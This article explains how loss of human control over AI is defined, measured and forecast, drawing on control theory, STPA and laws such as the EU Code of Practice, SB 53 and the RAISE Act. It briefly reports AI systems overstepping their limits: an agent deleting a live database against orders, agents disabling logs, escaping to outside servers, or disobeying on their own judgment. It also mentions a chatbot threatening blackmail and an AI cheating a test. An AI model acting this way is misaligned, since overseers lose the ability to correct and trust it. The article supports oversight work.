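# How loss of human control over AI is defined, measured and forecast

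## What control, oversight and autonomy mean

Loss of control over artificial intelligence (AI) is a situation in which AI systems act beyond people's ability to direct, correct or stop them. Researchers, governments and AI companies count it among the most serious risks of advanced AI. A forecast that people may lose control of AI can be checked only if it is clear what losing control would look like, and often it is not. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, written by an international group of experts and published in February of that year, says that AI systems showed early signs of the relevant abilities, but not at levels that would allow a loss of control. In July, *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) said that loss-of-control scenarios already exist "and have existed for a long time". The two publications define loss of control differently. In the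 report, it means that nobody controls the AI systems and that people could regain control only at extreme cost, if at all. In the paper, it means that people lose the ability to set goals and reach them, which AI far short of superintelligence can cause. Chin and colleagues also complain that even writers who discuss loss of control at length rarely first establish what control is, and they cite one who holds that people never had control and so cannot lose it.

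The forecast that machines will take control is older than the term "artificial intelligence". In *Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory*, a talk for a BBC radio discussion programme, the mathematician Alan Turing (1951) said that machines should be expected to take control at some stage. He cited Samuel Butler's novel *Erewhon* (1872), although Butler's machines never do take control, as a footnote in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) notes. Norbert Wiener (1960), in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, argued that machines act so much faster than people that human criticism may arrive long after it is of any use, and "we may not know, until too late, when to turn it off". Wiener thought a mild version of this had already happened, since checkers programs that learned from past games could beat their own programmers after 10 to 20 hours of play. The statistician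 I. J. Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, described a runaway process in which a machine better than any person at every intellectual task would also be better at designing machines, so its successors would far exceed human intelligence. In a much-quoted passage, Good called such a machine the last invention people need ever make, provided that it is "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". Good nevertheless believed that human survival depended on building one early.

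Of the three, Wiener came nearest to describing something a person could observe. His account also separates control from oversight, a distinction that later writers often blur. Control is the ability to direct, correct and stop an AI system. Oversight is the ability to see what the system is doing and judge it, with or without the power to change it. Wiener compared the human operator to a patient with locomotor ataxia, who may have sound muscles and motor nerves but cannot stand up without feedback about the body's position. Someone who has a working off switch but doesn't know when to press it has much the same problem. In Wiener's example, a bottle factory runs at maximum output until its owner goes bankrupt on unsold bottles. He could have halted the line at any time, but learned six months too late that he should have.

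Oversight becomes harder as AI systems do more by themselves. An AI agent is an AI model that uses software tools to take actions over many steps, with little or no human approval of each one. It might create files, fill in forms on websites or pass part of the work to other agents. Autonomy is how much an AI system decides and does without human approval. It depends on both what the model can do and what people allow it to do. For example, the same model has much more autonomy when it is allowed to rent computers and move money than when it only answers customers' questions.

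### Alignment is a separate matter

An AI system is aligned with someone if it pursues the objectives that person intends. A system is misaligned if it pursues aims that its developers or users did not intend. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes two ways this can happen. Sometimes developers train a system on a goal that only approximates what they want. Sometimes the goal is right, but the system learns the wrong lesson from its examples. For instance, researchers trained an agent to collect a coin in a video game, always with the coin in the same place. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old place.

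Alignment, oversight and control do not always occur together. Suppose a woman gives an AI assistant her calendar and credit card, and it books the flights and hotels she would have picked herself. She never reads the confirmations. The assistant is aligned with her, but nobody oversees it. Her good trips are weaker evidence of alignment than she might think, because an assistant with slightly different aims could have booked the same trips for months.

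Suppose the developer trained the assistant to arrange trips that customers do not cancel, and it learned to choose non-refundable fares, which customers seldom cancel. Neither the customer nor the developer wanted this, so the assistant is misaligned. But it has to ask her before it pays. She reads the fare rules, refuses the purchase, and tells it to look for a flexible ticket. She loses ten minutes but keeps control. If the assistant had notified her of every purchase without letting her refuse any, she would have had oversight without control.

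An AI system can be misaligned while humans still control it. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) describes a well-known example, in which an early version of a leading chatbot told a philosophy professor "I can blackmail you, I can threaten you". Nobody had intended the chatbot to make threats, but its developer could still change or withdraw it.

Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, describe alignment with the developer as sufficient but not necessary for control. A perfectly aligned system stays controllable, and safety measures may be enough to control a misaligned one. The claim that alignment is sufficient depends heavily on the alignment being perfect. Someone who can judge alignment only from behaviour still needs oversight, and a record of good behaviour does not show that people could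 have stopped bad behaviour.

Whether a system is aligned also depends on whose intentions count. An assistant that steers travellers towards hotels that pay its developer a commission, as the developer intends, is aligned with the developer but not with the travellers. The 2025 edition of the expert report reserved "misaligned" for systems that conflict with the intentions of both developers and users. In the 2026 edition, the relevant party depends on the context and can be society as a whole.

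### Four kinds of control

An AI assistant that asks before making a payment is slower and more tiresome to use than one that pays without asking, so people have an ordinary reason to give up some control. A classification by the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy can serve as a list of the steps by which they do so. In *On Controllability of AI* (2020), he imagines a passenger in a self-driving car who says "Please stop the car!" and describes four responses.

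| Kind of control | What the car does | What the passenger no longer decides |
|---|---|---|
| Explicit | Stops immediately, even in the middle of the highway | Nothing |
| Implicit | Stops at the first safe opportunity, perhaps on the shoulder | Exactly when and where to stop |
| Intention-based | Infers that the passenger probably wants a restroom and pulls in at the next rest stop | What the order was for |
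| Delegated | Waits for no order and stops at the gym, on the view that a workout would do the passenger good | Whether to stop at all |

Yampolskiy calls the third kind "aligned control". Uuk and colleagues renamed it "intention-based" to distinguish it from alignment in general, and the newer name is clearer.

Under explicit control, the passenger has to think of everything, including the lorry behind. Implicit control removes that burden but adds a short delay. Intention-based control spares the passenger an explanation but introduces a new kind of error, since the car may infer the wrong intention and the passenger may find out only from where the car goes. At the last step, in Yampolskiy's words, "AI is in control", though the passenger may be healthier as a result. Under the definition in *Impossibility Results in AI* (2021), one system controls another if it can influence the other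 so as to reach the outcomes it wants. A passenger who is delighted to arrive at the gym therefore has a good outcome but no control, because nothing the passenger did brought it about.

In 2020 Yampolskiy placed Siri, Apple's voice assistant, on the first step. An AI agent can hardly work at that step, because a request such as "sort out my trip to Lisbon" leaves nearly everything open and the agent has to fill in the details by guessing what the user wants. An agent that books trips without being asked is already on the fourth step.

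Yampolskiy argues that literal obedience is dangerous, and impossible for an order such as "Disobey me", while delegation leaves people subject to the AI system's choices. Moving from obedience to delegation trades control for safety, and he concludes that no arrangement provides both, partly because people in control also give harmful orders. The paradoxical order seems to prove little, since people don't need a machine that can obey every possible sentence. The trade-off is a more serious problem, but Yampolskiy argues it for what he takes to be the worst case, a superintelligence that keeps improving itself, and he rejects the idea of partial safety where humanity's existence is at stake. He grants that people can fully control a program that plays tic-tac-toe.

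Most AI agents fall somewhere between those two, and people can choose a different step for each kind of decision. The traveller may let her assistant choose the seat but decide on any payment above a certain sum herself. The important thing for her is whether she can take back a decision she has handed over.

### Active and passive loss of control

People can lose control of an AI system in two ways. In passive loss of control, they delegate so much, or understand so little, that they can no longer intervene in practice. Uuk and colleagues, summarising the 2025 expert report, name competitive pressure and strong trust in AI decisions as the causes. The decisions then become so complex or opaque that effective oversight is impractical. In active loss of control, an AI system evades or resists oversight, for instance by concealing what it does or preventing its own shutdown. *The 2026 Singapore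 Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) covers both kinds under one heading. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* limits its chapter on loss of control to the active kind and refers readers elsewhere for the passive kind.

Active loss requires three things, according to that chapter: AI systems able to undermine human control, a propensity to use that ability, and a setting that gives them the opportunity. The propensity may come from misalignment, which is the more common worry, but a person can also instil it. The 2025 edition quotes a founding figure of machine learning who has argued that "we should not resist succession" by AI. It warns that, without adequate safeguards, one motivated person with a capable enough system might cede control by instructing it to resist all interference and ignore later requests, including that person's own.

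The two kinds of loss leave very different evidence for checking a forecast. Active loss consists of events, such as a system disabling a monitor, copying itself to an outside server, or continuing to run after an operator has sent the command to stop. Investigators can look for these events in logs, unless the system has altered the logs.

Passive loss may involve no event. For example, an employer might book all its travel through the assistant for ten years and let its travel department go. The off switch would still work, but pressing it would strand several hundred people, and nobody left at the company would know the airline contracts or how to rebook by hand. Someone watching the assistant would see nothing wrong. To find the loss, the employer would have to try doing without the assistant. Some researchers have proposed "reliance drills", in which organisations test whether their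 staff depend too heavily on AI. Passive loss has received especially little study, according to the 2025 edition, so the scarcity of reported cases is weak evidence that it is rare.

Passive loss of control can also make active loss of control more harmful. The harm a resisting system could do depends on how critical the processes around it are, what it can reach and what it has permission to do, and people increase all three when they delegate. Competitive pressure gives companies a reason to increase them faster than they build safeguards.

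### One system, one company, society

Even when the kind of loss is settled, "people lost control" is incomplete without specifying which people and what they lost control of. Chin and colleagues argue that control is always relative to both, and that losing it at a lower level does not necessarily mean losing it at a higher one. Three levels matter most for AI.

The lowest level is a single AI system, where the question is whether its operators can direct, correct and stop it. The next level is the company that builds AI systems and increasingly runs on them. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026) lists the losses that an AI developer and its executives would regard as unacceptable, including lost revenue, a damaged reputation and the loss of human control over the company's internal infrastructure or codebase. The highest level is human influence over society.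 The concern here, which Chin and colleagues take from Jan Kulveit and colleagues, is that people become "unable to meaningfully command resources or influence outcomes" as AI takes over their roles in the economy, culture and the state.

Control can be lost at any one of these levels and remain at the other two. If an AI agent copied itself to a rented server that its developer could not reach, the developer would still run its own business, and the rest of the world might hardly notice. The 2025 edition cites the precedent of computer viruses, which have long spread in large numbers, almost irreversibly, without causing the internet to collapse. The comparison is limited because an ordinary virus does not make plans.

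A company's engineers might be able to halt any single agent within seconds but still depend on a codebase that agents wrote and no employee understands. They could not halt all the agents at once without halting the company. A court or a government could still order the company to close, so society would have kept a form of control that the company's staff had lost.

In the reverse case, every company could direct and stop each of its AI systems while most people lost their say in what those companies, and the governments that rely on them, decide to do. This is harder to see because a test of any one system would find no problem. Yampolskiy writes, "If a random user is allowed to control AI you are not controlling it". Similarly, a company's control over its AI systems doesn't give citizens control over the company.

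The levels are distinct, but a failure at one can affect the others. A company that has lost control of its codebase will find it harder to notice that an agent has escaped. If the company also builds systems that banks and ministries depend on, its failure may spread to them.

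## What being in control requires and how it fails

Suppose a sixty-person firm sells appointment software to dental clinics. AI agents maintain the software by fixing bugs, updating the outside code it relies on, and releasing new versions, thirty of them on some days. Twelve engineers give the agents their tasks, read a sample of the changes, and can restore an earlier version if something breaks. To decide whether the firm controls its software, Chin and colleagues would ask whether it achieves its aims, which are that clinics can book appointments and that nobody else can read their patients' records. The engineers might instead point to the stop button, or to the parts of the code they still understand.

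One definition of control is the ability to set plausibly attainable goals and reliably achieve them. Under this definition, being able to direct, correct and stop an AI system is a means to achieving goals, and it may not be enough, just as a farmer with a great harvest will stay hungry if he cannot cook. The definition also excludes goals that come about by themselves, such as the sun rising, or by luck, such as winning the lottery without cheating. It deliberately sets no numerical threshold for reliability, since the level needed depends on the goal and on who sets it.

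### Four requirements

The firm must first be able to set goals and change them. People can lose this ability completely, as a comatose patient does, or in one area, as a parliament does when it deadlocks on a single bill. Often they can still set goals but cannot drop them. Chin and colleagues describe a tourist who hits a traffic jam on the way to the airport and refuses to leave the planned route, though a small change of plan would have saved the holiday. AI can cause the same rigidity when an organisation has paid so much for a system built around one goal that it won't pay again to change it. The dental software firm would be in this position if its managers decided to put stability ahead of new features, but six months later the agents were still releasing thirty versions a day because nobody knew how to reorganise their work.

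The second requirement is a working control loop of sensing, deciding and intervening, repeated until the goal is reached. A thermostat, for example, reads the temperature, compares it with the setting and switches the heating on. Each stage can fail while the others work. Sensing failed on Air France Flight 447 when ice blocked the airspeed sensors. Deciding failed before the *Challenger* launch in 1986, when managers chose to launch although engineers had correctly identified the danger that a rubber seal would fail in the cold. Intervening failed in 1994 when the racing driver Ayrton Senna could not steer because the steering column had broken. At the software firm, an alert might show that the servers are running but not that bookings have stopped reaching the clinics. Human review of the agents' changes is another way the firm senses problems, but its capacity is limited. Even if an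 engineer notices the fault and orders the earlier version back, that version might be unable to read the database because the agents have since changed its format.

A loop can also run perfectly and have no suitable response to offer. The British psychiatrist W. Ross Ashby, a founder of cybernetics, worked out in the 1950s how many responses a controller needs at the least. In cybernetics, variety means the number of different states or actions available to something. Ashby's law of requisite variety, in its simple form, is:

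number of distinct outcomes ≥ number of disturbances ÷ number of responses

Suppose 100 kinds of fault can hit the firm's software and the engineers have 20 responses, such as restoring an earlier version, switching off a feature or withdrawing an agent's permissions. Ashby assumed that the same response to two different disturbances produces two different outcomes. With 20 responses, then, at most 20 kinds of fault can lead to the same outcome. However well the engineers choose, the 100 kinds of fault will lead to at least 100 ÷ 20 = 5 different outcomes. If the only acceptable outcome is that the clinics notice nothing, at least 80 of the 100 kinds of fault will end badly.

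The firm can improve its control without learning new responses by adding buffering, which is passive protection that weakens disturbances before anyone has to react. If every clinic kept a printed copy of the day's appointments, many short failures would no longer matter. An online reference page, *The Law of Requisite Variety*, states the law in logarithms, which turns the division into a subtraction, and subtracts another term for buffering. Buffering that halved the variety of disturbances would lower the minimum in the example from five outcomes to three (2.5, rounded up).

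Ashby's assumption is often false for software, where restoring yesterday's version may fix thirty different faults with the same result. Under the law, those thirty count as one kind of fault, so the figure of 100 depends on how the engineers classify faults. The law also doesn't account for how often each fault occurs. If the 20 faults the engineers can handle make up 99% of incidents, the firm may do well for years. It would do much worse against an attacker or a misaligned agent that could deliberately cause one of the other 80.

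Chin and colleagues distinguish between what a system can do and what it will do in practice. In 2014 the Swiss air force had the aircraft to respond to an incident but flew only in business hours, so France and Italy had to step in. The firm would have the same weakness if only two engineers had permission to stop all the agents and both were asleep. AI can also reduce what people are able to do. Chin and colleagues cite trials by Liu and others (2026) in which participants worked on fraction problems with an AI assistant until the researchers withdrew it without warning. These participants then solved 57% of the test problems, against 73% for people who had never had the assistant. The difference may partly reflect annoyance at losing help they expected, and the trials do not show what happens to a professional's skills over several years.

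Finally, the parts of a system must have goals that are compatible with the goals of the whole, at least where they interact. A delivery company can ignore its driver's wish to learn the guitar, but if the driver wants to steal the parcels, the driver is in control and the company is not. Parts can also work against each other without either being disloyal. Two booksellers' pricing programs on Amazon once reacted to each other until one book was priced at more than $23 million. At the software firm, one agent might delete code that looks unused, to save money, while another restores it every night because a test refers to it.

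An organisation can restrict misaligned parts, but doing so usually reduces the variety of its responses. If two engineers have to sign off every change, the agents will stray less, but they will also be unable to close a security hole at night when no engineer is available. Chin and colleagues think an organisation has to keep adjusting this trade-off, and they see the trade-off as one reason nobody ever has absolute control.

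The four requirements overlap, so the same event can often be classed under several of them. Chin and colleagues describe a December 2025 incident in which Kiro, a coding agent at Amazon, deleted and rewrote a cloud environment, causing a regional outage of more than 13 hours. They report it second-hand, and Amazon has disputed that its AI tools were to blame for a later run of failures. They class the incident as a failure of goal-setting because, in their view, the agent reset some of Amazon's goals. That seems strained, since Amazon's managers could still set whatever goals they liked and the problem was an intervention that nobody wanted. Counts of incidents by requirement will therefore depend partly on who classifies them.

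### Accidents as failures of control

Safety engineers in other industries have worked with a similar idea for decades. In the System-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes (STAMP), which Nancy Leveson set out in a 2012 book, an accident happens because a control loop no longer keeps some process within its safety limits. Components that each work as intended can still combine to cause a fatal accident. System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) is the method for finding such combinations in advance. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues, 2025) adapts it to systems that contain AI.

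An analyst applying STPA to the dental software would begin with the losses the firm wants to prevent, such as strangers reading patients' records. The analyst would then look for hazards, which are system states that lead to a loss if conditions are bad enough. A released version that lets one clinic open another clinic's files is a hazard even if no clinic has tried it.

The next step is to diagram who controls what. The engineers are the controller, and the software and its agents are the controlled process. The engineers send commands and permissions to the process through channels that STPA calls actuators. Logs, alerts and samples of the agents' changes go back to the engineers and serve as sensors.

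The analyst then takes each command in turn and asks how it could be unsafe. STPA has four standard answers, which for the command "stop all agents" might look like this:

- The engineers fail to give it when they should.
- They give it when they shouldn't, and interrupt an agent halfway through converting the database.
- They give it too late or in the wrong order, for instance by restoring the old version first, so that an agent reinstalls the new one before it stops.
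- They keep it in force for the wrong length of time, and let the agents resume before anyone has found the cause.

Barrett and colleagues expect timing and duration to be especially troublesome with AI, because of the difference in speed that already worried Wiener.

The last step is to explain why the engineers might give an unsafe command, or why a safe one might go wrong. The fault may lie in their rules for deciding. They might know that they ought to stop the agents but refuse because three hundred clinics would lose their bookings. Or the firm might relax its rules after a year without incidents, mistaking luck for proof that the rules were unnecessary. The fault may also lie in what STPA calls the process model, the controller's picture of what it controls. Engineers can underestimate the agents' abilities and give them too much access, or overestimate those abilities and rely on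 the agents for work they cannot do. An agent that behaves well in tests but differently afterwards would also give the engineers a false picture.

Other faults occur in the channels or the agents. An agent might report false results, or treat a genuine order as coming from an impostor. Barrett and colleagues also include an agent that ignores a command because it understands the firm's objectives better than the engineers do and recognizes that obeying would cause a hazard. The patients' records would be safer because the agent disobeyed. The engineers would still have lost control in the ordinary sense, because the agent did not carry out their order, but under the goal-based definition the firm might have kept control.

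The two approaches fit together fairly well, and between them they give the firm a list of things to measure.

| Requirement | Nearest part of STPA | What the firm could measure |
|---|---|---|
| Setting and resetting goals | Choice of losses to prevent | Days between a change of priorities by managers and its first effect on releases |
| Sensing | Sensors | Share of deliberately planted faults that alerts or reviewers find |
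| Deciding | Controller's rules | Share of alarms that met the written conditions for a stop and led to one |
| Deciding | Process model | How often engineers correctly predict the effect of a change |
| Intervening | Actuators | Time needed to stop every agent and restore service in an unannounced drill |
| Variety of response | Available commands | Share of known kinds of fault that engineers can repair without the agents |
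| Aligned subsystems | Behaviour of the controlled process | Share of changes that work against the firm's goals, and how often agents undo each other's work |

For the last row, it matters which changes the engineers review. Barrett and colleagues describe a hypothetical intelligence agency whose AI agent reads chat messages and flags bomb plots. Human supervisors sample both the flagged and unflagged messages, and compare the agent's flags with threats they learned about from other sources. Similarly, an engineer who read only the changes the agents had marked as risky would miss every fault the agents had overlooked or hidden.

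The firm would also have to repeat the measurements. According to Leveson, control often decays during long periods without accidents, as people grow complacent and their understanding of the system goes out of date. After an accident, organisations tend to deal with the event that triggered it but not the conditions that allowed it. Regular audits can find the decay earlier. A restoration drill that took twenty minutes in January and three hours in June is a warning even if no clinic has lost a booking.

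The example of the imaginary agency shows that the method is usable, but not that it predicts real accidents. Barrett and colleagues do not promise a complete list of hazards, and they leave open whether the method would work for AI far more advanced than present systems. Their analysis covers people who supervise a running process that contains AI, but not interactions among several agents. The dental software firm has many agents, so it would have to go back to Chin and colleagues' work to analyze the agents that undo what others have done. STPA also lists ways to fail but does not estimate how likely each one is.

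### Whether the definition is too broad to forecast with

Under either approach, people can lose control without any AI gaining it. Chin and colleagues give the example of courts flooded with AI-generated fake evidence, which takes much more work to check than to produce. The courts may stop reaching sound verdicts even though no AI system is deciding cases or trying to get anything from them. In Ashby's terms, the courts face many more disturbances but have no more responses to them. The software firm could lose control in the same way if other companies' agents began to send it ten thousand bug reports a day.

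Such losses are not new. In 2010, trading algorithms that did not use AI reacted to one another and briefly crashed the stock market. The *Titanic* could have stayed afloat with four of its watertight compartments flooded, but the iceberg opened five. The ship sank, and most of the passengers died because there were too few lifeboats. Chin and colleagues accept that smaller losses are common: "People miss trains. Companies damage goods. Governments lose elections."

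This makes the definition a poor basis for a forecast as it stands. If a missed train counts, the prediction that people will lose control because of AI by 2030 has already come true, so a forecaster would learn nothing by asking about it. A useful question has to specify the people, their goal, how reliably they must achieve it and by when.

Chin and colleagues add that the most important thing about a failure is whether people can recover from it. They compare this with stability in mathematics, where some disturbances die away and others grow. For the software firm, a question with all of these parts filled in might be: "In an unannounced drill in 2027, will the engineers stop every agent and give 95% of clinics a working booking system within four hours?" Two people who disagree about AI could watch the drill and agree on the answer. They would also need to know how similar firms did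 before using agents, or they might blame AI for a weakness software companies have always had.

The word "attainable" creates a harder problem. Suppose the firm once aimed to understand all of its own code, found that it no longer could, and dropped the aim. If its remaining goals are all attainable and it achieves them, the firm is fully in control under the definition, although most engineers would say it had lost something important. Chin and colleagues partly address this by counting it as a failure when lower goals drift away from the higher ones they are supposed to serve. But higher goals can drift too, and a society that slowly came to expect less influence over its own affairs could still count as in control. The best protection is probably to write down the goals beforehand, with a date, and keep measuring against that list.

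With those additions, the definition is useful for forecasting, mainly as a template for writing questions. Forecasters cannot use it to decide when an ordinary failure becomes the kind of loss of control that people fear from AI.

### Whether people ever had control, and whether they should want it

Chin and colleagues attribute to Lee (2021) the view that people may never have had control, since failures of control are so common. They also discuss Watson and Brezovec (2025), who call control a fantasy and hold that outsiders can disturb a complex social system but never command it.

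Chin and colleagues concede much of this, including that no one can be certain of reaching a goal, no control loop is perfect, and no one has a response to everything. But a shepherd with a dog can control where a flock goes without directing each sheep. Watson and Brezovec themselves recommend that people observe how a system works and shape its conditions, which is close to what Chin and colleagues mean by indirect control. Anyone who drops the word "control" will also need another word to distinguish people who can steer a system towards their goals from those who cannot.

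The reply works well for the software firm. If its engineers can restore service in an hour this year and need three days next year, they have lost something, whatever we call it. The reply works less well for humanity as a whole, which has no central authority and no agreed list of goals. Chin and colleagues cite the repair of the ozone layer as a case where humanity noticed a problem, decided to ban the chemicals responsible and carried out the ban. That is a good example, but one success is little evidence of how much control humanity has had in general. Given Lee's objection, it is therefore fair to expect forecasters who predict that humanity will lose control to say first what people were previously able to do.

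Nyholm (2022) questions whether control is always worth having. As Chin and colleagues summarise the argument, control can be direct or indirect and more or less robust, and its value depends on what a person controls. Self-control is usually good, but control over other people, as in slavery, is not, so some kinds of control over AI might also be wrong. Vacek (2023) responds by defending limited yet considerable control over AI systems. Chin and colleagues partly avoid this dispute because their definition concerns people's control over the things they care about, and people might keep that control without directly controlling every AI system.

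The comparison with slavery applies only if an AI system has interests that control could harm. If some systems do, people would have a moral reason to give up part of their control, and a forecaster should still record that they had done so. Barrett and colleagues cite a 2025 essay by Francesca Gomez for the opposite view, that losing control of an AI system is a psychological harm in itself, but they note that most writers treat loss of control as a dangerous state that may or may not lead to harm. A driver who skids on a wet road and recovers, for example, has briefly lost control but suffered only a fright. A forecast can treat whether people have lost control separately from whether that is bad, as long as it records what control they gave up on purpose and whether they could still take it back.

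## How laws, expert reports and companies define loss of control

Governments and expert groups have written definitions of loss of control that a forecaster could adopt, but an event that clearly counts under one definition can fall far short of another. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), at the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, reviewed 130 works on where AI progress might lead and found that most never used the term. Other industries offered no ready-made meaning either. In aviation, the term can mean that an aircraft has left its intended flight path, which a pilot may be able to correct. In the nuclear industry, it can mean a runaway chain reaction or a mislaid radioactive source.

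### The competing wordings

The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which companies can sign to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act, has one of the broader definitions of loss of control. It covers the risk of "humans losing the ability to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". The expert reports use much narrower definitions. The 2025 edition of the International AI Safety Report required AI systems to be outside anyone's control, with "no clear path to regaining control". Stix and colleagues pointed out that it was unclear whether this included cases where people could regain control, but only with great difficulty and at great cost. The 2026 edition explicitly includes cases where the cost would be extreme.

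*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* keeps the phrase about having no clear path. The 2025 edition applied that phrase to "advanced AI systems such as AGI" (artificial general intelligence, or AI that can do most cognitive work as well as people). The 2026 edition leaves out AGI, so its definition could now include less capable systems. It also covers people deliberately releasing highly autonomous agents. Some agents already earn cryptocurrency to keep themselves running, and an owner who released one could lose control of it even if the agent never evaded anyone.

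*Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025), from the research organisation RAND, defines loss of control as situations in which "human oversight fails to adequately constrain an autonomous, general-purpose AI", with unintended and potentially catastrophic consequences.

On 29 September 2025, Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced a bill, the U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025). Its definition of loss of control has seven parts, and an AI system needs to meet only one of them. The first six cover a system that acts against its instructions, breaks its operators' rules, changes safety constraints without authorisation, goes beyond its intended scope, pursues different goals, or subverts oversight or shutdown. The seventh covers other unpredictable behaviour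 and is the only part that mentions harm.

*California Senate Bill 53* (2025), a state law known as SB 53, requires developers to report "loss of control of a frontier model causing death or bodily injury" but doesn't define "loss of control". New York adopted the same phrase in the amended version of its Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026). As drafted in July 2026, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill, drops the condition about death or injury but also leaves "loss of control" undefined.

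Company safety policies deal more with what models are able to do than with actual loss-of-control events. Google DeepMind, for example, has committed to assessing whether its models have capabilities that could help them "undermine human control". A model could have such capabilities without ever having disobeyed anyone. Each company writes its own policy (Meta's is called the Advanced AI Scaling Framework), and Somani and colleagues found that the industry had not agreed on when to escalate a risk.

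| Text | How capable must the AI be? | Is it control or oversight that people lose? | Must the loss be irreversible? | Must there be harm? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| European Union, Code of Practice | General-purpose, with capabilities high enough to pose a "systemic risk" | Control | No | No |
| International AI Safety Report 2026 | General-purpose | Control | Yes, or extremely costly to reverse | No |
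| *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* | "Advanced" | Control | No clear way back | No |
| Somani and colleagues, RAND | General-purpose and autonomous | Oversight | No | Yes, unintended and potentially catastrophic consequences |
| U.S. Senate, Hawley–Blumenthal bill | Any AI system | Either | No | Only under the seventh part |
| State of California, SB 53 | Trained with more than 10²⁶ operations | Control | Not stated | Death or bodily injury |
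| New York State Senate, RAISE Act | Trained with more than 10²⁶ operations | Control | Not stated | Death or bodily injury |
| U.S. House of Representatives, FRONTIER Act | Trained with more than 10²⁶ operations | Control | Not stated | No |
| Google DeepMind, safety policy | Able to help undermine human control | Control | No loss need have happened | No |

The research literature is even more divided on capability than the sources in the table. Some researchers tie loss of control to AI that is more intelligent than people, or to superintelligence, while the computer scientist Stuart Russell requires only a "sufficiently capable machine". State lawmakers avoided this dispute by setting a threshold for the number of calculations used in training. A company can work out that number before training starts, which makes the rule easy to apply, but it is only a rough guide to capability. A developer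 with a more efficient training method could build an equally capable model below the threshold, and California would then encourage the developer to report an incident but not require it. From 2027, the state's Department of Technology must recommend each year whether to update the definition of a frontier model, but the law doesn't require it to do the same for "loss of control".

The difference between control and oversight is smaller than it looks in the table. Somani and colleagues expect oversight to constrain the AI system, which makes it partly a form of control, and the Singapore Consensus glossary includes monitoring in "control". The distinction still affects whether some cases count as loss of control. Suppose an agent deletes its own activity log but obeys every other order, including an order to stop. This meets the Hawley–Blumenthal definition because the agent has subverted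 oversight, but it arguably does not meet the EU's, because people can still direct the agent, modify it and shut it down.

### A deleted database

In 2025 a coding agent deleted the entire live database that a piece of software depended on, although its user had told it not to make any changes. Stix and colleagues think this arguably counts as loss of control under the EU wording, since the user could not reliably direct the agent. They make the same argument about an AI system that cheats to score highly on a test instead of doing the task as its user wanted. The deletion does not count under the International AI Safety Report's definition, even on the broadest reading, because people regained control easily.

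That definition requires the loss of control, not the damage, to be hard to reverse. Without a backup, the user would have lost the data for good, but control would still have returned as soon as somebody stopped the agent. An agent that escaped and did nothing harmful for a year would count from the start if nobody had a realistic way to regain control of it.

The deletion may not count even under the EU wording, for two reasons. First, the word "reliably" suggests a pattern, and one disobeyed order may be a lapse by an agent that nearly always obeys. The Code does not say how often a model must fail before it stops being reliable. Second, the Code lists loss of control as a systemic risk, which must have a significant impact on the EU market and be able to spread at scale. The loss of one database meets neither condition. The deletion fits the sentence that Stix and colleagues quote, but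 under the Code as a whole it is probably better treated as a warning sign of loss of control than as an instance of it.

The agent's behavior clearly meets the Hawley–Blumenthal definition, because acting against its instructions is enough. It probably also broke its operators' rules and exceeded its intended scope. Read literally, the definition would also cover a chatbot that writes 130 words when its user asked for 100.

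As far as Stix and colleagues report, nobody was hurt, so the deletion would not meet the loss-of-control rule in California or New York. If the database had belonged to a hospital and a patient had been harmed because a drug allergy was missing from the records, whether the rule applied would depend on the meaning of "loss of control", which is undefined. The hospital might say that a developer whose agent ignores a direct order has lost control of it, while the developer might say that this was a serious software fault and that its engineers could have stopped the agent at any moment. Both would be ordinary uses of the term. Under the FRONTIER Act as drafted in July, they would have the same argument even if no patient had been harmed.

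It is also unclear, for a different reason, whether the incident meets RAND's definition. Oversight failed to constrain the agent and the consequences were unintended, but whether they were "potentially catastrophic" depends on what else the agent could have reached. The incident is hardly relevant to Google DeepMind's phrase, because ignoring an instruction does not show that an agent could defeat people who were trying to stop it.

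### What developers have to report

The California and New York statutes define a "catastrophic risk" as one that could kill or badly injure over 50 people, or destroy property worth over $1 billion. A model can create such a risk in three ways: by evading the control of its developer or user, by giving expert-level help with weapons of mass destruction, or by committing cyberattacks or serious crimes without meaningful human oversight. Press accounts often wrongly give the figures in this definition as the threshold for loss of control. For example, Booth (2026), in the *TIME* article *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model*, wrote that companies in the two states must disclose an incident only if it could cause harm on that scale.

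What companies must report is a "critical safety incident", and catastrophic risk is only part of that definition. Both states list four kinds:

- Someone gains unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights (the numbers, set in training, that determine how it behaves), or alters or removes them, and death or bodily injury results.
- A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
- Loss of control of a frontier model causes death or bodily injury.
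- A frontier model deceives its developer to subvert controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to elicit this, in a way that shows a materially increased catastrophic risk.

A single injury is therefore enough to require a report of loss of control. Bloomberg Government's *New York's RAISE Act Is the Blueprint for AI Regulation to Come* correctly treats loss of control as a separate trigger for reporting. The deception rule requires no injury, but it again refers to catastrophic risk and applies only when the model deceives its developer, so it would not cover a coding agent that lied to a customer about what it had deleted. The loss-of-control rule would not apply to incidents in which nobody is hurt, such as the July 2026 break-in by OpenAI's models at the AI hosting company Hugging Face, so Booth's mistake does not change how that rule treats them.

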